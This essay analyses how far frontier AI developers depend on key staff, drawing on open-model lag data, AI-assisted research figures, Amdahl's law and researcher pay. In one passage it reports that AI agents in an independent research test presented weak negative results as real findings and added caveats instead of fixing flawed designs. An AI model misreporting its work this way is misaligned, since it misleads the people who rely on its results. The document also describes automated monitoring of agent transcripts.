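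The threshold also excludes some very capable teams. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.2, less than half the threshold. Yet V3.2 scores 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, almost the same as the 146.7 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. So more than a dozen organisations have staff who can train a model at or near this scale. This was the frontier from 2023 to 2025, and the largest runs are now far bigger.

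### What outsiders can learn without the people

A downloadable model preserves the result of a training run. Anyone with enough chips can run and adapt Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, even if everyone who built it has left the company. But the files don't contain the training data, the experiments that failed or the reasons for each choice. Papers and published code supply some of that, and AI systems have made published work much easier to reuse. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

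The leading developers publish much less. Epoch estimates how much computation went into each of the 33 models and rates the precision of each estimate. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has a high-precision estimate, compared with nine of the other 14. If outsiders can't tell how much computation went into a model, they are unlikely to know how its developers mixed the data or fixed a failing training run.

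Unpublished knowledge may still be written down, though. Anthropic keeps enough internal messages and documents to measure from them how much of its research AI systems do, which suggests that a new employee there would find a great deal in writing. AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) can also answer some of the questions newcomers used to ask colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the kind of unwritten knowledge that a departing engineer would be expected to take with them.

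### What the open-model lag shows

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. This short lag is the main evidence for the view that staff at the leading companies are replaceable. If only a few people at a few companies knew how to reach a given level of capability, everyone else should need years to match it.

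Open models probably lag by more than four months. Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Its private-test figures may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms that may serve them badly.

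Even eight months is a short lead, and shorter than the leaders used to have. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't close the gap completely. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider R1 of little economic use, but judge that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed ones.

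However, a short lag doesn't prove that followers could have reached the same level alone. They can learn from the leaders' models through distillation, and even without it they know which approaches worked. The lag figures don't separate copying from independent skill. If the leaders stopped, followers that depend on copying would slow down too, but nobody outside the follower companies can say how many of them do.

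Followers also have far less computing power. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot used an estimated 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ operations for models released between December 2025 and January 2026, while Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 11 to 16 times as high. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the AI computing capacity of a major Huawei data centre at 7% of that of the world's largest. If hardware is holding these developers back, their lag overstates the difference in skill. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out half a year after xAI's Grok 4 and scored about the same, with around 1% of the estimated computation. Copying may account for some of that, but it would be hard to do without very good engineers. However, a team that has never had the chips for the largest training runs hasn't shown that it could manage one.

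Comparing rich companies with each other avoids the hardware problem. By late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch's index, Google's best model 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. These companies hire from each other, so their skills are not independent. But at least four organisations could train a model close to the best by then, which is stronger evidence against dependence on any one of them than the open-model lag is.

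### How much of the research AI systems do

The companies that sell AI systems make the largest claims about those systems doing AI research. Anthropic credits Claude with over 90% of its recent code contributions. Rai adds that code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average and that engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work. These figures are a poor guide to research progress, because a team can write much more code without learning proportionally more.

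Anthropic's other measure, which is more relevant here, rates its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

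In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

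Both companies want investors to believe that their systems can speed up research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", with each model helping to build the next. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The evidence may improve somewhat, because Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

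Agents did much worse in an independent test in the summer of 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional chip time and access to the open web to produce a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

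The agents did all the engineering without help. They also proposed research directions close to those the human authors had taken, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

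The test covers only two papers, neither about training a frontier model. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. The models tested are also no longer the newest. However, in November 2026 Epoch tested six models, including the stronger Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

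### Fewer staff, more important supervisors

The company figures and the independent tests fit together fairly well. AI systems now do most of the coding and much of the routine experimentation, and they are much worse at choosing what to study and recognising when an approach has failed. A formula from computing known as Amdahl's law shows how this changes the value of the remaining human work:

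speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI can take over and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project needs 1,000 hours of work, 800 for coding and running experiments and 200 for deciding and checking. Twenty-five people working 40 hours each could finish it in a week. If agents cut the 800 hours to 40, the project would need 240 hours, so six people could finish it in a week, and the speed-up would be about 4.2. The speed-up could not exceed 5 however fast the agents were, because the 200 hours of human judgement would remain.

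The project loses 4% of its labour when one of the 25 resigns, and 17% when one of the six does. The developer becomes more dependent on each person only if it shrinks the team. If it keeps all 25 and runs four projects instead, each person is still 4% of its workforce. Frontier developers have been expanding quickly, so they are now closer to running more projects than to shrinking teams, but shrinking may become more common if projects keep needing fewer people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from the company in which people still set the research direction and 100-person companies do the work of 100,000-person organisations.

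Supervision of AI agents already depends on a small amount of human attention. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. That is roughly 11 to 19 for each member of its technical staff, which is estimated at 1,600 to 2,650 people. One of its monitoring systems flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. If an organisation like this lost its experienced supervisors, the agents would keep producing code and experiments, so the loss might hardly affect output at first, but it would affect which mistakes went unnoticed.

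Automation also widens the pool of possible replacements. Someone with good scientific judgement but modest programming skills was once a poor candidate for this work and may now be a strong one. In the longer term, automation could shrink the pool if newcomers used to acquire judgement by doing the routine work that agents now do. The American weapons laboratories had to find new ways to train designers once testing stopped, and AI developers may face the same problem. There is no good data on this yet.

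### The case that people remain decisive

The lag and automation figures don't capture what a leading company learns from training runs that nobody else has attempted. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving users. Companies rarely publish their failed experiments. Researchers who have seen many plausible ideas fail know which ones to skip, and a competitor without those researchers would have to repeat many of the same failed experiments.

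This matters most for the largest runs, because some faults appear only at that scale and nobody can practise fixing them on a smaller cluster. In Epoch's mid-2025 list, only Anthropic and xAI have models estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations, although several OpenAI and Google models have no numerical estimate and may also exceed that level. The teams that do these runs have also learned to work together, and the research on inventors suggests that this is hard to rebuild with new colleagues.

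Inflection is the best example. It trained two of the models on Epoch's list, then in March 2024 Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff. The company survived but gave up competing at the frontier. However, its rivals were already much richer, and the difficulty of paying for ever larger training runs may have been one reason the staff left.

Anthropic tells investors that it might fail to keep key staff. This is weak evidence that it depends on them, because a company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to mention anything that could go wrong. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing has 93 pages of risks.

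This is good evidence that losing a whole team could badly hurt a single developer, but much weaker evidence that it would hurt the field, because most people who leave take what they know to another developer. The field would lose that knowledge only if they stopped doing this work, or if one company had run experiments that no other company could afford to repeat. The second is becoming more likely. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

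### What very high pay is evidence of

No employer would offer a researcher hundreds of millions of dollars if it could hire someone just as good for a normal salary, so employers must at least believe that such researchers are rare, though other factors also affect the size of the offers.

Rivalry is one reason a researcher's pay may not reflect their effect on AI progress. Suppose two companies are racing for a market that will bring the winner $20 billion in profit, and each has a 50% chance. Hiring a researcher from the rival raises the first company's chance to 51%, which is worth $200 million to it. Keeping that researcher is worth the same to the rival. The bidding could therefore approach $200 million even if customers would get an equally good model on the same day whoever won. In that case the pay reflects the researcher's effect on which company wins, and is a very poor measure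 of their effect on AI progress.

Pay also rises with the size of the budget a researcher influences. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Someone who makes that spending 1% more productive was worth about $4 million a year to the company in 2023 and is worth about $400 million a year now, even if their skill is no rarer than before.

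The highest pay probably reflects both scarcity and rivalry, with the amount of money at stake increasing the effect of both, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate them. If only scarcity mattered, equally skilled people at universities and small firms would get similar offers, whereas rivalry would lead companies to favour direct competitors' staff. The famous offers of 2025 went largely to competitors' staff, which fits rivalry, but the press is also most likely to report offers of that kind. The very top packages are poor evidence about the core group as a whole, because they are hundreds of times the average 2024 salary, before shares and bonuses, for technical AI roles at five American companies.

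Shares make the pay figures even harder to interpret, because their value can rise with the company's valuation even if no rival has made an offer. They made up about 65% of the pay bill at OpenAI's British subsidiary in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a stock-market listing could let employees sell the shares they have earned. Those who do will have less financial reason to stay. If many experienced people then leave Anthropic and its models still keep pace with its rivals', that will be better evidence than pay of how much the company depends on particular people.
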